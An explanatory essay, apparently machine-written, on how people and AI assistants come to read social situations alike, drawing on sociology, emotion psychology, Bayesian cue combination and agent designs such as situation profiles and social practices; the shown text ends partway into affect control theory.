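# How people and AI systems can come to read social situations the same way

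## What it means to read a social situation the same way

Reading a social situation means working out what is going on between people from what they say and do and from the circumstances. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. AI systems also have to do it when they draft messages or give advice about colleagues and relatives, and a person and a system can interpret the same words differently.

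In a constructed example, a supervisor writes to an employee, "We need to talk tomorrow," and the employee asks an AI assistant to draft a reply. The employee knows that the report due on Friday is late, but the assistant has only the message. The employee therefore reads it as a rebuke, while the assistant reads it as a request to find a time and drafts, "Sure, happy to! I'm free any time after ten." The draft is polite and, as far as the assistant can tell, appropriate. But if the supervisor is angry about Friday, it will look as though the employee has forgotten the deadline or does not care about it.

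### Cues, context and readings

A social cue is an observable signal, such as a facial expression, a tone, a word or a silence, from which people infer something about others. The supervisor's five words are a cue, and so is the lack of any greeting or stated subject. *Towards Social AI* (2024), a survey of research on machines that take part in social interaction, points out that non-verbal cues often clarify the subtler feelings around what people say. A typed message carries hardly any of these cues, so the reader has to rely on context, which is everything surrounding a cue that affects its meaning, including the setting, the roles, the shared history and the culture. The user's and the assistant's accounts differ only because the user has one piece of context, the missed deadline, that the assistant lacks.

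A social situation consists of two or more people, their roles, their relationships and the occasion. It overlaps with context, since the supervisor's rank is part of the situation and also affects what the message means. The American sociologist W. I. Thomas argued in *The Behavior Pattern and the Situation* that the most important content of a situation, for a human being, is the attitudes and values of the other people in it. On that view, the user faces whatever the supervisor now thinks about Friday, as well as a meeting at an unknown hour.

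Finally, a reading is what a person or an AI system takes a social situation to be and to mean. Applied to an AI system, the word implies nothing about inner experience. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, describes social awareness as the capacity to perceive, interpret and respond to the signals, emotions and perspectives of others, and a reading is the product of the interpreting. The assistant took in every word of the message correctly and wrote a good answer to a scheduling request, but it misinterpreted the message. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) makes a similar distinction for support agents (software that helps people in their daily lives). It treats features such as the place and the roles as input, and then has the agent reason about what the situation means for the user. An assistant could have a complete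 list of such features and still miss the meaning.

### Why a reading matters when no fact settles it

Sociologists have long held that people act on their readings of situations. Thomas (1923), in *The Unadjusted Girl*, argued that "a stage of examination and deliberation", which he called the definition of the situation, comes before any self-determined act. Nobody defines situations from scratch, because a child enters a group that has already defined the general types of situation and worked out rules of conduct for them. Thomas saw a lasting rivalry between the definitions a person makes spontaneously and those that society supplies. The user's unease at "we need to talk" probably comes in part from a definition society supplied, since many people have learned that the phrase opens a certain type of conversation.

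In 1928 W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote the sentence that sociologists now call the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Thomas was thinking about evidence. In his *Comment on Blumer's Appraisal of Thomas and Znaniecki's 'The Polish Peasant'*, he argued that a researcher can learn a good deal from a letter or life history that is plainly wrong about the facts, because even a delusional or fabricated document represents attitudes that may pass into action. For example, someone who wrongly believes they are being persecuted will still behave like a persecuted person.

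The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the theorem its best-known illustration in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and when enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, the bank fails. Merton explains that people respond to the objective features of a situation and also, sometimes mainly, to the meaning it has for them.

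The bank example shows more than the theorem claims, which is only that beliefs, even false ones, have real consequences. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a later treatment of Merton's concept, calls that claim a truism and reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a particular kind of dynamic process. Merton himself defined it as a false reading that evokes behaviour which then makes the reading come true. Suppose the supervisor wanted only to plan next month, but the user reads the message as a rebuke and sends three paragraphs of apology. The unrequested apology is a real consequence of a false reading. If it then leads the supervisor to decide that Friday needs a serious conversation after all, the user's reading has come true in the way Merton described.

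Another possibility matters more for AI systems. The supervisor may have typed the message between other tasks, without deciding how hard to press. If so, when the user has to answer that evening, there is not yet any fact about whether tomorrow's talk is a rebuke, and the user's answer will help decide what the talk becomes. An assistant cannot then be right or wrong about the talk as it can about a date, but its reading can still match or differ from that of the person it is writing for.

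The main argument against the theorem, as EBSCO's *The Thomas Theorem* reports, comes from structural functionalism, the school that explains social life by its institutions. It holds that social structures make people react differently and that reality lies in a series of social facts. A supervisor can discipline a subordinate however either of them interprets the message, which limits how much anyone should expect from a change of reading. But the supervisor's authority affects the draft only through how the user and the assistant understand it, and an assistant that has not registered that authority will write as if to a friend.

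### Three things that "agreement" can mean

Suppose someone reports that the user and the assistant "agree" about the message. The report could mean several things. *Toward a Sociological Model of Consensus* (1967) found two distinct meanings of consensus in the sociological literature: agreement, and co-orientation, which concerns how the parties stand towards one another's views. Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti (2025), in *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs*, bring a similar pair of terms to people and AI systems. Conceptual alignment obtains when mental representations are sufficiently compatible; mutual understanding obtains when minds "mutually infer they agree". Neither term covers what to do next, so it takes three terms to describe the user and the assistant:

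- *Matching readings*: both read the situation the same way, whether or not either knows it.
- *A shared reading*: the readings match, and each party has grounds to believe that the other holds the same one.
- *Agreement on the response*: both favour the same action.

A user and an assistant can read a situation the same way without both knowing that they do. Suppose the assistant has seen the missed date in the project calendar and, like the user, reads the supervisor's message as a rebuke. The user doesn't know the assistant has access to the calendar, so when it produces a sober draft, the user cannot tell whether it has grasped the problem or writes to every supervisor that way. The user then either explains everything that happened on Friday, although the assistant already has that information, or throws away a good draft.

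The opposite error is more dangerous. People lose track of what they have told an assistant and what they have only thought. A user who wrongly assumes the assistant knows about Friday will think the two of them share a reading of the situation when their readings don't even match. The user may then send the cheerful draft after only a glance.

Scheff's *Awareness Structures* builds on the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman to offer a way of counting such errors. At the first level, two parties agree or disagree with a proposition, such as that the message is about Friday. At the second, each perceives, correctly or not, whether they agree. At the third, each perceives, correctly or not, whether the other has perceived this. Each party can make one error at the second level and one at the third, so the pair can make up to four. Scheff grades relations from solidarity, with no errors,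 to complete alienation, with four. The user who wrongly supposes that the assistant knows about Friday has made an error at the second level.

A shared reading differs from Scheff's solidarity in that it requires the two readings to match. On Scheff's scale, two people who disagree count as fully attuned if they both know they disagree. A shared reading also stops at the second level. In principle the levels go on forever (I know that you know that I know), and Scheff, following Goffman, treats how many of them matter as an empirical question. Two levels will usually be enough for one short email.

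An engineering definition of shared understanding avoids talk of minds, which helps if it seems odd to ask what an assistant has "grounds to believe". In *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems*, a group of agents has shared understanding when its members can refer to each other's similar internal representations. An assistant meets something like this condition once the user has told it about the Friday deadline and it has taken that deadline into account in its answer. The deadline then belongs to their common ground, which is what both sides of a conversation take themselves to know and assume together.

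Conversation analysts, who study how talk proceeds turn by turn, would object to this way of speaking. *Repair* sets out their view that people understand each other when they treat what they can observe as enough to carry on, not when their mental representations are similar. If they later discover that they came away with different accounts, the exchange still succeeded at the time. By that standard, the user and the assistant understood each other at six in the evening, when the user said thanks and pressed send. This is a fair description of how conversations keep moving, but it leaves no name for the problem that already existed at six and came to light at ten the next morning, which can reasonably be called a mismatch between their readings.

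Two parties can read a situation the same way and still disagree about how to respond. Once the user tells the assistant about Friday, both read the message as a rebuke. The user wants to apologise at once, in writing, while the assistant suggests confirming a time and keeping the explanation for the meeting. They disagree about what suits a subordinate in this position, and because that is a question of norms, no further fact about the message will settle it. *From insight network to open policy practice*, which deals with public decision-making, separates understanding from consent more sharply. It treats participants as having a shared understanding once they know what they disagree about and why, even if they agree on nothing else. That may be enough for a policy debate, but the user can send only one version of the draft. Scheff concedes that mutual awareness is not always enough. His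 example is a captain who believes that the earth is round and a crew who believe that it is flat, who cannot sail together however well attuned they are.

The user and the assistant can also agree on a response while reading the situation differently. Both might settle on "Yes, ten o'clock works for me," the assistant because it answers a scheduling request and the user because anything longer would amount to an admission in writing. An observer who saw only the sent message would conclude that they read the situation the same way. The difference shows when the supervisor replies, "Bring the project file," and the assistant proposes a cheerful confirmation while the user starts to prepare a defence.

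### Why good values do not suffice

An assistant that wants exactly what the user wants will still draft the wrong reply if it misreads the message. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) starts from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's principle that behaviour is a function of the person and the situation, and concludes that a support agent must represent both. Values are part of the person, and they rank outcomes without determining which outcome a given reply will bring about.

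To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the user would score a cheerful reply at +1 if the supervisor only wants to find a time and at −5 if a rebuke is coming. A sober reply scores 0 in the first case, because it is a little stiff, and +2 in the second. If *p* is the probability of a rebuke, the cheerful reply is worth (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p* on average and the sober one is worth 2*p*, so the sober reply is better whenever *p* is above one in eight. The user, who knows about Friday, puts *p* at 0.9 and would choose the sober reply. The assistant uses the same scores but puts *p* at 0.05, so it chooses the cheerful one.

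The same sum shows how closely two readings need to match. An assistant that put *p* at 0.3 would be far less worried than the user but would still write the sober reply. The framework for multi-agent systems calls this looser standard shared task-oriented understanding, which means that the agents' interpretations are similar enough for a particular task. An assistant at 0.3 is close enough to the user's reading to choose the tone of one email, but too far off to advise the user on whether to prepare for a disciplinary meeting.

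An assistant with good values should often ask the user before writing. If one question would settle the matter, the answer is worth 7*p* on the same scores to an assistant inclined to the cheerful reply, or 0.35 when *p* is 0.05. Suppose the interruption takes 0.1 off the score. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the assistant puts the chance of a rebuke above roughly 1.4 per cent. Below that, an assistant that cares about the user's time will not ask, even if its reading is wrong. Its good values lead it to ask only if it has enough doubt, and that doubt is part of how it reads the situation.

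Merton's human example is a fair-minded union member in 1940s America who supports keeping Black workers out of the union because, as he sees it, they break strikes. He believes he learned this from his own observation and does not see that exclusion from the unions had left many of them little other work. Merton accepts that the man means well, but nothing prompts him to question his reading, because everything he observes seems to confirm it. The assistant with the supervisor's message is in a similar but milder position, since nothing in the message's five words conflicts with reading them as a request to find a time.

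## Why the same cue means different things in different situations

Most people would trust a face more than a typed message like the supervisor's, because a face seems to show anger or fear plainly. Psychologists have tested that trust by changing what surrounds a face and by hiding the face altogether.

### The face, the body and the scene

In *Angry, Disgusted, or Afraid?* (2008), Hillel Aviezer and colleagues placed photographs of the same facial expression on bodies whose postures and props suggested different emotions. Viewers named different emotions for the face depending on the body. The effect was greatest when the face resembled the expression that usually goes with the body's emotion, such as when a disgusted face, which looks similar to an angry one, was placed on an angry body.

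The body does not always influence how people read a face. *Asymmetries of Influence* describes a later experiment by Aviezer and two other colleagues, in which a sad body disrupted how adults read an angry face, whereas an angry body had no such effect on a sad one. Psychologists also disagree about when the body has its effect. Aviezer's group had argued from eye movements that it alters perception at an early stage. *A hierarchical model of social perception* tested this with adaptation, in which looking at one face for a while changes how the next one looks. The body changed which emotion people named for an angry face, but it did not change how that face affected the look of the next one. This suggests that people perceive the face first and combine it with its surroundings later.

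A disgusted face on an angry body is also an odd sight. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* that clashing pairs may encourage participants to discard one cue and rely on the other, so the study design could produce part of the effect.

Film scenes avoid this problem because the face and the surroundings belong together. *The Role of Visual Context in Emotion Recognition* (Chen, 2020) reports experiments first published with David Whitney in 2019. In the first, 33 people watched silent Hollywood clips in which a blurred mask hid one character's face and body. As each clip ran, they moved a mouse over a grid to rate the hidden character's valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how calm or agitated the character was). Another 32 people rated the same characters with nothing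 hidden. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.76 for valence and 0.73 for arousal, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

A correlation of 0.35 remained after Chen controlled for the ratings of the other person in the scene. Chen did this because that person was still visible, and viewers might have rated them instead.

A second experiment tested whether context adds anything once people can see the face and body. Some participants saw whole clips, some saw only the character, and some saw only the surroundings. Of the variance in the whole-clip ratings that Chen's model could explain, 20.5 per cent was unique to the character, 14.6 per cent was unique to the context, and 58.3 per cent was common to both. This overlap helps to explain why people manage fairly well when one of them is missing. Film directors choose scenery to suit a mood, so Chen repeated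 the test with home videos and documentaries. There, 23.2 per cent was unique to the context and 17.8 per cent to the character, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nobody knows what a film character really feels, so Chen uses the consensus of viewers who saw everything as a stand-in for the truth. The experiments therefore measure whether people's readings match, not whether they are correct. The experiments also cover only visible context, and no one could learn about the missed deadline by looking harder at the supervisor's office.

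### How often a face shows what people expect

Without its surroundings, a face may be a weaker cue than it seems. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines the "common view" that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression. It cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 76 studies and 4,487 people. The expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion, which suggests that angry people usually do not scowl.

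That percentage measures reliability, or how often people make the expression when they feel the emotion. Someone who sees a scowl also needs to know its specificity, which depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Most of the studies did not report this, so the low average is compatible with a facial expression being either a strong cue or a worthless one. Suppose that people scowl in 22 per cent of angry episodes. If they also scowl in 2 per cent of other moments, seeing a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by eleven. If they scowl in 22 per cent of other moments too, perhaps because of small print or bright sunlight, a scowl is no evidence of anger.

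Some cues are known to be unreliable signs of a particular feeling. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips, as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported feeling.

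Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they argue that these links are too unreliable across situations and cultures for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

Defenders of universal expressions have a good deal of evidence, much of it about how people label faces. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, healthy adults correctly label about 80 per cent of the faces in perhaps the most standard set of photographs. *Anger*, a Penn State textbook chapter, describes a 1987 study by the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues in which most participants across ten cultures identified anger. When Barrett questioned universality in a newspaper article, the psychologist Dacher Keltner and a co-author replied that she was undermining well-founded science and that such disputes belonged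 in journals.

More recently, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and described twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Studies that looked for six fixed expressions could have missed these patterns, which may partly explain the low figures in the meta-analysis.

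The usual objection to the labelling studies is that participants who have to choose from a short list of emotion words can reach the expected answer by elimination. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes a study by Barrett in which Himba participants in Namibia, given no emotion words, sorted photographs of faces into piles they chose themselves. Like Americans, they kept smiles together and wide-eyed faces together, but they put scowls, grimaces and frowns into the same pile. Barrett and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies of small, remote societies. Before 2008, studies that supplied a list of words found moderate to strong agreement with the common view. Later studies with a list found weak to moderate agreement, and later studies that let people choose their own words found no support.

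Another objection is that the standard photographs show stereotypes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions, and viewers judged the photographs differently once they had read the scenario.

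Much of this dispute eases once we distinguish people's beliefs about expressions from the expressions they actually make. When researchers asked students in several countries to pose emotions, the poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar across countries, and much closer to the common view than spontaneous expressions are. People in many places seem to share an idea of what an angry face looks like, even though angry people often do not make that face. The shared idea still helps with deliberate signals, so a smiling emoji after "We need to talk tomorrow" would have reassured the user whatever the supervisor's actual expression.

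### Cues that set the context

In the experiments with faces, the researchers supplied the context and the participants judged the cue. In conversation, people also use cues to work out what the context is. This idea is central to the anthropological linguist John Gumperz's theory of how people understand talk. In Gumperz (2009), *Contextualization conventions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1982, he proposes that people can understand any utterance in many ways and choose between them based on what they think is happening. The signals that guide this choice, which he called contextualization cues, include pitch, tempo, laughter and choice of words. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Contextualization cues* (2021) gives the example of "I love that idea", which can be sincere or sarcastic depending on how the speaker says it.

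Listeners need the context to understand an utterance, but they also need the utterance to work out the context. Levinson (1997) argues in *Contextualizing 'Contextualization Cues'* that this seems circular only if one assumes that message and context are separate. Someone who hears "Even Harry will come" learns that Harry was among the least likely to come, although nobody has said so. Someone who hears "What are you doing tonight?" expects an invitation. In both cases the listener builds part of the context from the utterance and then uses it to understand what was said.

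A contextualization cue has a less fixed meaning than a word like "even". Levinson compares it to a knot in a handkerchief, which reminds its owner to remember something but doesn't record what. The listener has to infer the rest, usually from several cues together, and the same cue can lead to different conclusions on different occasions.

In the supervisor's message, the missing greeting, the missing subject and the phrase "we need to", which is heavier than "can we", may all be cues of this sort. Together they suggest a serious talk. Once the user reads the message that way, a later "Bring the project file" will sound like part of a reprimand, though it would have seemed routine the week before.

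Levinson adds that people handle most of these cues without being aware of them and learn them only through long exposure to a particular network of people. Gumperz's cases include a failed job application and a lost welfare benefit, where small differences in ways of speaking led each side to misjudge the other. So an assistant may not learn everything that matters by asking the user. The user can report the missed deadline but may be unable to say what made the wording seem cold.

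### Culture and the weight of the surroundings

Some cues change meaning from one culture to another. Barrett and colleagues cite a quick raise of the eyebrows. Samoans use it for a general "yes", among other things, while in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other. Europeans and Americans greet friends with it but not strangers, so its meaning depends on the relationship even within a culture. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and the Maori of New Zealand see a sign of threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that the common view assigns to fear.

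Culture can also affect how much people consider the surroundings. In *Placing the Face in Context*, Takahiko Masuda and colleagues (2008) showed Japanese and Western participants cartoons of a central figure who looked happy, sad, angry or neutral. The people around the figure showed either the same emotion or a different one. Their expressions influenced how the Japanese participants judged the central figure, but did not influence the Western participants' judgments. In a second study, which tracked eye movements, the Japanese participants spent more time looking at the surrounding people than the Western participants did.

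Both groups saw the same picture, so missing information cannot explain the difference. Two people may know the same facts about the supervisor's message and still read it differently if one attends mainly to its wording and the other to how the whole team has been behaving that week. Nationality is only a rough guide to which of these a given user will do. Goel and colleagues found that individuals differ in how much they rely on the situation, and that these differences were moderately stable over two weeks.

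### Combining a cue with its context

Probability theory can specify how much weight a cue and its context should each get. In 2015 the psychologists Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how people combine the two when they infer an emotion. Their 2018 paper, *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, treats this model as part of a wider account, in which ordinary people reason about emotions using an intuitive theory that situations cause emotions and emotions cause facial expressions.

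Let *e* be an emotion, *s* the situation and *f* the face. Bayes' rule states that the probability of the emotion, given both pieces of evidence, is proportional to P(*e* | *s*) × P(*f* | *e*, *s*). If the situation affects the face only through the emotion, the second term reduces to P(*f* | *e*), which is itself proportional to P(*e* | *f*) / P(*e*). The result is the model's equation:

P(*e* | *s*, *f*) ∝ P(*e* | *s*) × P(*e* | *f*) / P(*e*)

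Both of the other terms already take into account how common the emotion is in general, P(*e*), so the model divides by P(*e*) to avoid counting it twice.

In the original experiments, the model's predictions closely matched people's judgements. But Goel and colleagues note that the situations were narrow, such as how much money someone had won in a gambling game, and that some of the faces were computer-generated caricatures. They tested the model on 604 acted faces, each paired with the scenario behind it, covering 13 emotions. Knowledge of the situation alone predicted people's judgements as well as the full model did, and sometimes better, while the face alone was not enough to predict them. People relied more on the face for emotions whose expressions they often see in daily life, such as happiness.

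A plain average of two cues can predict people's judgements about as well as Bayesian weighting, which gives more weight to the less ambiguous cue. Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) compared the two methods in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, using three experiments with 944 participants in total. When they predicted one group's average ratings from those of others, the plain average correlated better with people's judgements, at 0.895 against 0.872 for still images and 0.906 against 0.886 for video. In the last experiment, each person rated the character alone, the context alone and the full scene. Bayesian weighting then did slightly better, at 0.596 against 0.589, though the plain average still fitted some individuals better.

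Bayes' rule is therefore a safer guide to what a reader ought to conclude than to the sum that people do in their heads. For the supervisor's message, suppose there are only two possibilities: the supervisor is displeased or merely busy. A displeased supervisor sends a curt message with probability 0.8, and a busy one with probability 0.4. The user knows about the missed deadline and, before the message arrives, puts the chance of displeasure at 0.6. Afterwards it should be:

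(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75

The assistant knows of no deadline and takes this for a routine week, in which the chance of displeasure is 0.1. For the assistant, the same message gives:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 = 2/11, or about 0.18

A reader who averaged the probabilities from the message and the context would be less accurate in both cases. With no context and even starting odds, the message would put the probability of displeasure at about 0.67. Averaging that with 0.6 gives 0.63, which is too low, because two signs of displeasure should together make it more likely than either does alone. Averaging it with 0.1 gives 0.38, about twice the probability that the evidence supports in a routine week.

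These figures are less extreme than the 0.9 and 0.05 used earlier for the same pair. With the scores given there, even 0.18 is enough to make the sober reply the better choice, though the difference between 0.18 and 0.75 would still matter for larger decisions, such as how to prepare for the meeting.

The user and the assistant both noticed that the message was curt, and neither misjudged that cue. Each doubled the odds of displeasure, the user from 3:2 to 3:1 and the assistant from 1:9 to 2:9. The user's odds are therefore still 13.5 times the assistant's, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from 0.50 to 0.57.

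Better cue detection cannot close this gap, even for an AI model that scores highly on tests of recognising social cues. An assistant that sometimes missed curtness would gain from noticing it every time, but this message could raise its estimate that the supervisor is displeased to 0.18 at most. To reach 0.75 from the wording alone, the assistant would need a message 27 times as likely from a displeased supervisor as from a busy one. Further cues, such as a tone of voice, would help slowly if they were independent of the first. After five cues of the same strength, the user would be at 0.98 and the assistant at 0.78. One sentence from the user about the deadline would take the assistant to 0.75 at once, as long as the assistant gave the deadline the same importance as the user does.

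Context can also change how strongly a cue supports one interpretation over another. The figure of 0.4 assumes that this supervisor, when merely busy, usually writes something warmer. If the supervisor sends everyone five-word messages in every mood, both probabilities might be 0.9. The message would then be no evidence either way, and the user's estimate should stay at 0.6. Ong and colleagues' equation leaves out this effect because it lets the situation affect the cue only through the emotion, whereas Gumperz's approach suggests we should expect it. An assistant with access to a year of the supervisor's emails might know about this habit when a newly hired user does not.

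## How an AI system can represent what a situation means

When the user mentions the missed deadline, the assistant must update some internal description of the situation, and that update must affect the tone of its reply. Before language models could make sense of an ordinary paragraph, researchers designed such descriptions by hand and borrowed the contents from psychology and sociology. Most assistants now run on language models instead, but the older designs are still useful because they spell out what a reading of a situation might consist of. Researchers have begun to use language models to fill in these designs.

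### Situation profiles

Ilir Kola and colleagues proposed one design in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, which adapts each level of Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness to social life. The three levels are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

At the perception level, the agent collects features of the occasion, such as the setting, who initiated it and whether the user expects to give or receive help. It also collects features of the relationship, such as the other person's role and rank, how long the two have known each other and how well they get on. Sensors might detect that the user is having dinner with someone, but they can hardly distinguish a friend from a prospective employer, so the agent has to ask the user about relationships, mostly in advance.

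At the comprehension level, the agent turns these features into a situation profile, which scores how strongly each of several psychological characteristics applies. Kola and colleagues argue that a meeting with a supervisor means something different from a meeting with a potential client and calls for different support. They therefore object to other systems, which had treated comprehension as naming the type of event and so labelled two people in the same office "a meeting".

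At the projection level, the agent uses the profile to predict how the user is likely to behave and which of the user's values, such as independence or success, the situation will promote or hinder. It offers help if the user would prefer to behave differently or if the situation affects a value that matters to the user.

The characteristics come from DIAMONDS, a taxonomy that the psychologist John Rauthmann and colleagues published in 2014. They hold that people form impressions of situations much as they do of other people, by attributing traits to them. The table below lists the eight characteristics, each of which supplies one letter of the name. It also gives two invented profiles of tomorrow's talk, one for the assistant, which has only the message, and one for the user, who knows about the late report. Scores run from 1 (very uncharacteristic) to 6 (very characteristic).

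| Characteristic | A high score means that | Assistant | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | a job has to be done and details matter | 5 | 6 |
| Intellect | there is a chance to show intellectual ability | 4 | 4 |
| Adversity | someone may face criticism, blame or a threat | 2 | 6 |
| Mating | potential romantic partners are present | 1 | 1 |
| pOsitivity | the situation is playful, enjoyable and simple | 3 | 1 |
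| Negativity | the situation is stressful or frustrating | 2 | 5 |
| Deception | someone might be deceitful | 1 | 1 |
| Sociality | close relationships are present or could develop | 3 | 3 |

The two profiles show that the readings differ by four points on adversity and three on negativity. Because every profile scores the same eight dimensions, an agent can also compare situations that have little else in common, such as this talk and a dispute with a landlord. But a profile leaves out what the criticism is about, so a rebuke over a late report and one over a rude remark could have identical profiles and still need different replies.

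In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, Kola and two colleagues tested whether profiles help to predict behaviour. Each of 278 participants named five people they knew, described those relationships, and considered eight hypothetical meetings with people on the list. For each of the 2,224 meetings, participants rated its priority on a 7-point scale and the eight characteristics on a 6-point scale. The researchers used priority as a proxy for behaviour, assuming that someone with two clashing appointments would attend the one with the higher priority.

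The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When it used the participants' ratings of the characteristics, its predictions differed from the stated priority by 0.98 points on average. For an earlier random forest that used the features of the situations, the average difference was 1.35 points. What a meeting meant to someone therefore predicted its priority better than facts such as who they were meeting and where.

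In practice an agent would not have those ratings, because few users would fill in eight scales before every appointment. The researchers therefore trained eight more models, each predicting one characteristic from the features, and fed the predicted profiles into the priority model. The average error rose to 1.37, which eliminated the entire gain.

A profile calculated from the features contains no new information. If the features are *x* and the predicted profile is *g*(*x*), a priority model *h* that receives the profile calculates *h*(*g*(*x*)), which depends only on *x*. This model may predict better than a poor model that uses the features directly, but not better than the best possible one. The participants' own ratings did add information, because people know things about their colleagues and relatives that the features leave out.

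The researchers compared each model with a simple rule that always predicts the average rating, and the improvement varied by characteristic. For mating, the model reduced the average error from 1.03 to 0.85, and for duty from 1.55 to 1.34, perhaps because both depend heavily on who the other person is and what the occasion is. The improvements for adversity (from 1.36 to 1.29) and deception (from 1.09 to 1.04) were smaller and not statistically significant.

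Adversity matters most for the supervisor's message, but the supervisor has the same rank and the same relationship with the user whether or not a report is late, so a profile inferred from those features would be the same either way. The architecture includes a module that asks the user for missing information, such as the other person's role. But the features have no entry for a missed deadline, so once every entry is filled in, nothing would prompt the agent to ask about one.

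The figure of 0.98 may also make the ratings seem more informative than they are, because the same people supplied both the ratings and the priorities. Someone who cares about a meeting may rate everything about it higher, and someone who has just given it a high priority may rate its duty as high to be consistent. The study supports the claim that a person's reading of a meeting is related to the priority they give it, but it doesn't establish that an agent can work out that reading for itself. Profiles may still be useful for explaining an agent's suggestions, a use that Kola and colleagues examined in a separate user study.

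### Social practices

Much of social life is repetitive, and people often recognise an occasion and know at once what to expect. The computer scientist Frank Dignum built a representation around this kind of recognition. In *Interactions as Social Practices* (2018), he takes from sociology the idea of a social practice, an accepted way of doing things that people share and have made routine.

An agent that uses this representation observes the people, objects, place and time, and looks for a practice that fits them. When it recognises a lecture, for example, it can assign the roles of lecturer and student and expect the lecturer to start. The practice also supplies norms, a usual order of events, the actions available to each person and a condition that marks the end.

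The package includes what actions mean, partly in the form of "counts-as" rules, such as the rule that filling out a ballot in a polling place counts as voting. Raising a hand has one effect in an auction and another in a classroom, and the agent knows which to expect once it recognises the practice. *Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022) gives a fuller version in which actions have social results as well as physical ones. For example, a student who asks a question about a difficult topic may appear eager to learn, and may get more help from the lecturer later in the course.

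Dignum also defines the purpose of an action formally. When person *a* performs action *α* in context *c*, the purpose of the action is *φ* if the participants have a common belief that anyone in *a*'s position who does *α* in *c* wants *φ* and believes that *α* will bring it about. A common belief is more demanding than a shared reading, because everyone must hold it, believe that everyone holds it, and so on without end. The definition explains why nobody at a formal meeting has to justify checking the previous minutes, since everyone takes the purpose to be agreement about what happened last time.

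A practice leaves more freedom than a fixed script. In Dignum's example of taking children to school by car, the children must get into the car before it leaves, but the parent can choose the route and the conversation can be about anything. A practice is also broader than a norm such as stopping at a red light, which requires one specific act.

Dignum compares this with a programming language in which an agent works through a list of rules. Under one rule, the agent starts the car from an external electric connection if there has been frost, and under the next, it puts the children in the car and drives. If the cable will not attach on a frosty morning, the agent moves to the next rule and puts the children in a car that won't start. This happens because each rule's condition is used both to identify the situation and to check whether the plan can work. An agent that recognises the practice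 first can check separately whether the plan can work.

In the running example, the assistant might recognise a practice in which a manager calls in an employee over missed work. It would then expect the employee to confirm promptly and come prepared, and could predict that a breezy reply would look careless. If the practice were instead arranging a routine catch-up, the same reply would be fine.

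What the assistant drafts depends on which practice it picks, and this is the weak point of the approach. When more than one context applies, a function in Dignum's formalism selects the most salient one. The function must prefer a more specific context to a more general one, so it would favour "oral examination" over "conversation". But a reprimand is not a more specific kind of catch-up, and both can begin with "We need to talk tomorrow". Someone would have to add another rule to choose between them.

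Both papers also assume that the practices are given and fixed, although Dignum accepts that real practices change as people perform them. A designer would have to write out the practices in advance, including local ones such as one supervisor's habit of calling every chat about stationery "a talk". Dignum offers formal definitions and worked examples as a basis for building systems, but these don't establish whether users would find such an assistant's readings accurate.

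### Affect control theory

Affect control theory, developed by the sociologist David Heise, assumes that members of a culture share lasting feelings about kinds of people and behaviour. Researchers measure these feelings on three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (calm to lively). Survey participants rate words for people and behaviour between pairs of opposite adjectives, and the researchers average the ratings.

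*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) reports English speakers' average ratings of how nice, powerful and lively people in different roles are, on scales from −4.3 to +4.3. Professors are rated (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and students (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), so English speakers see the two as about equally nice, but see professors as more powerful and less lively. The paper says that averages from a few dozen participants are very stable over time and that people within a culture largely agree on them.

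The theory's input is an event with an actor, a behaviour and an object, such as "professor yells at student". The event creates momentary impressions that may differ from the lasting sentiments. After the yelling, for example, this professor seems less nice and more agitated than professors in general. Researchers estimated equations for these changes from surveys in which people rated descriptions of a few hundred events. The equations add values and also multiply some of them together. One term multiplies the actor's evaluation by the behaviour's, which captures the expectation that good people do good things.

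The output is a number called deflection, the weighted sum of squared differences between the lasting sentiments and the momentary impressions:

*D* = Σ *wᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *τᵢ*)²

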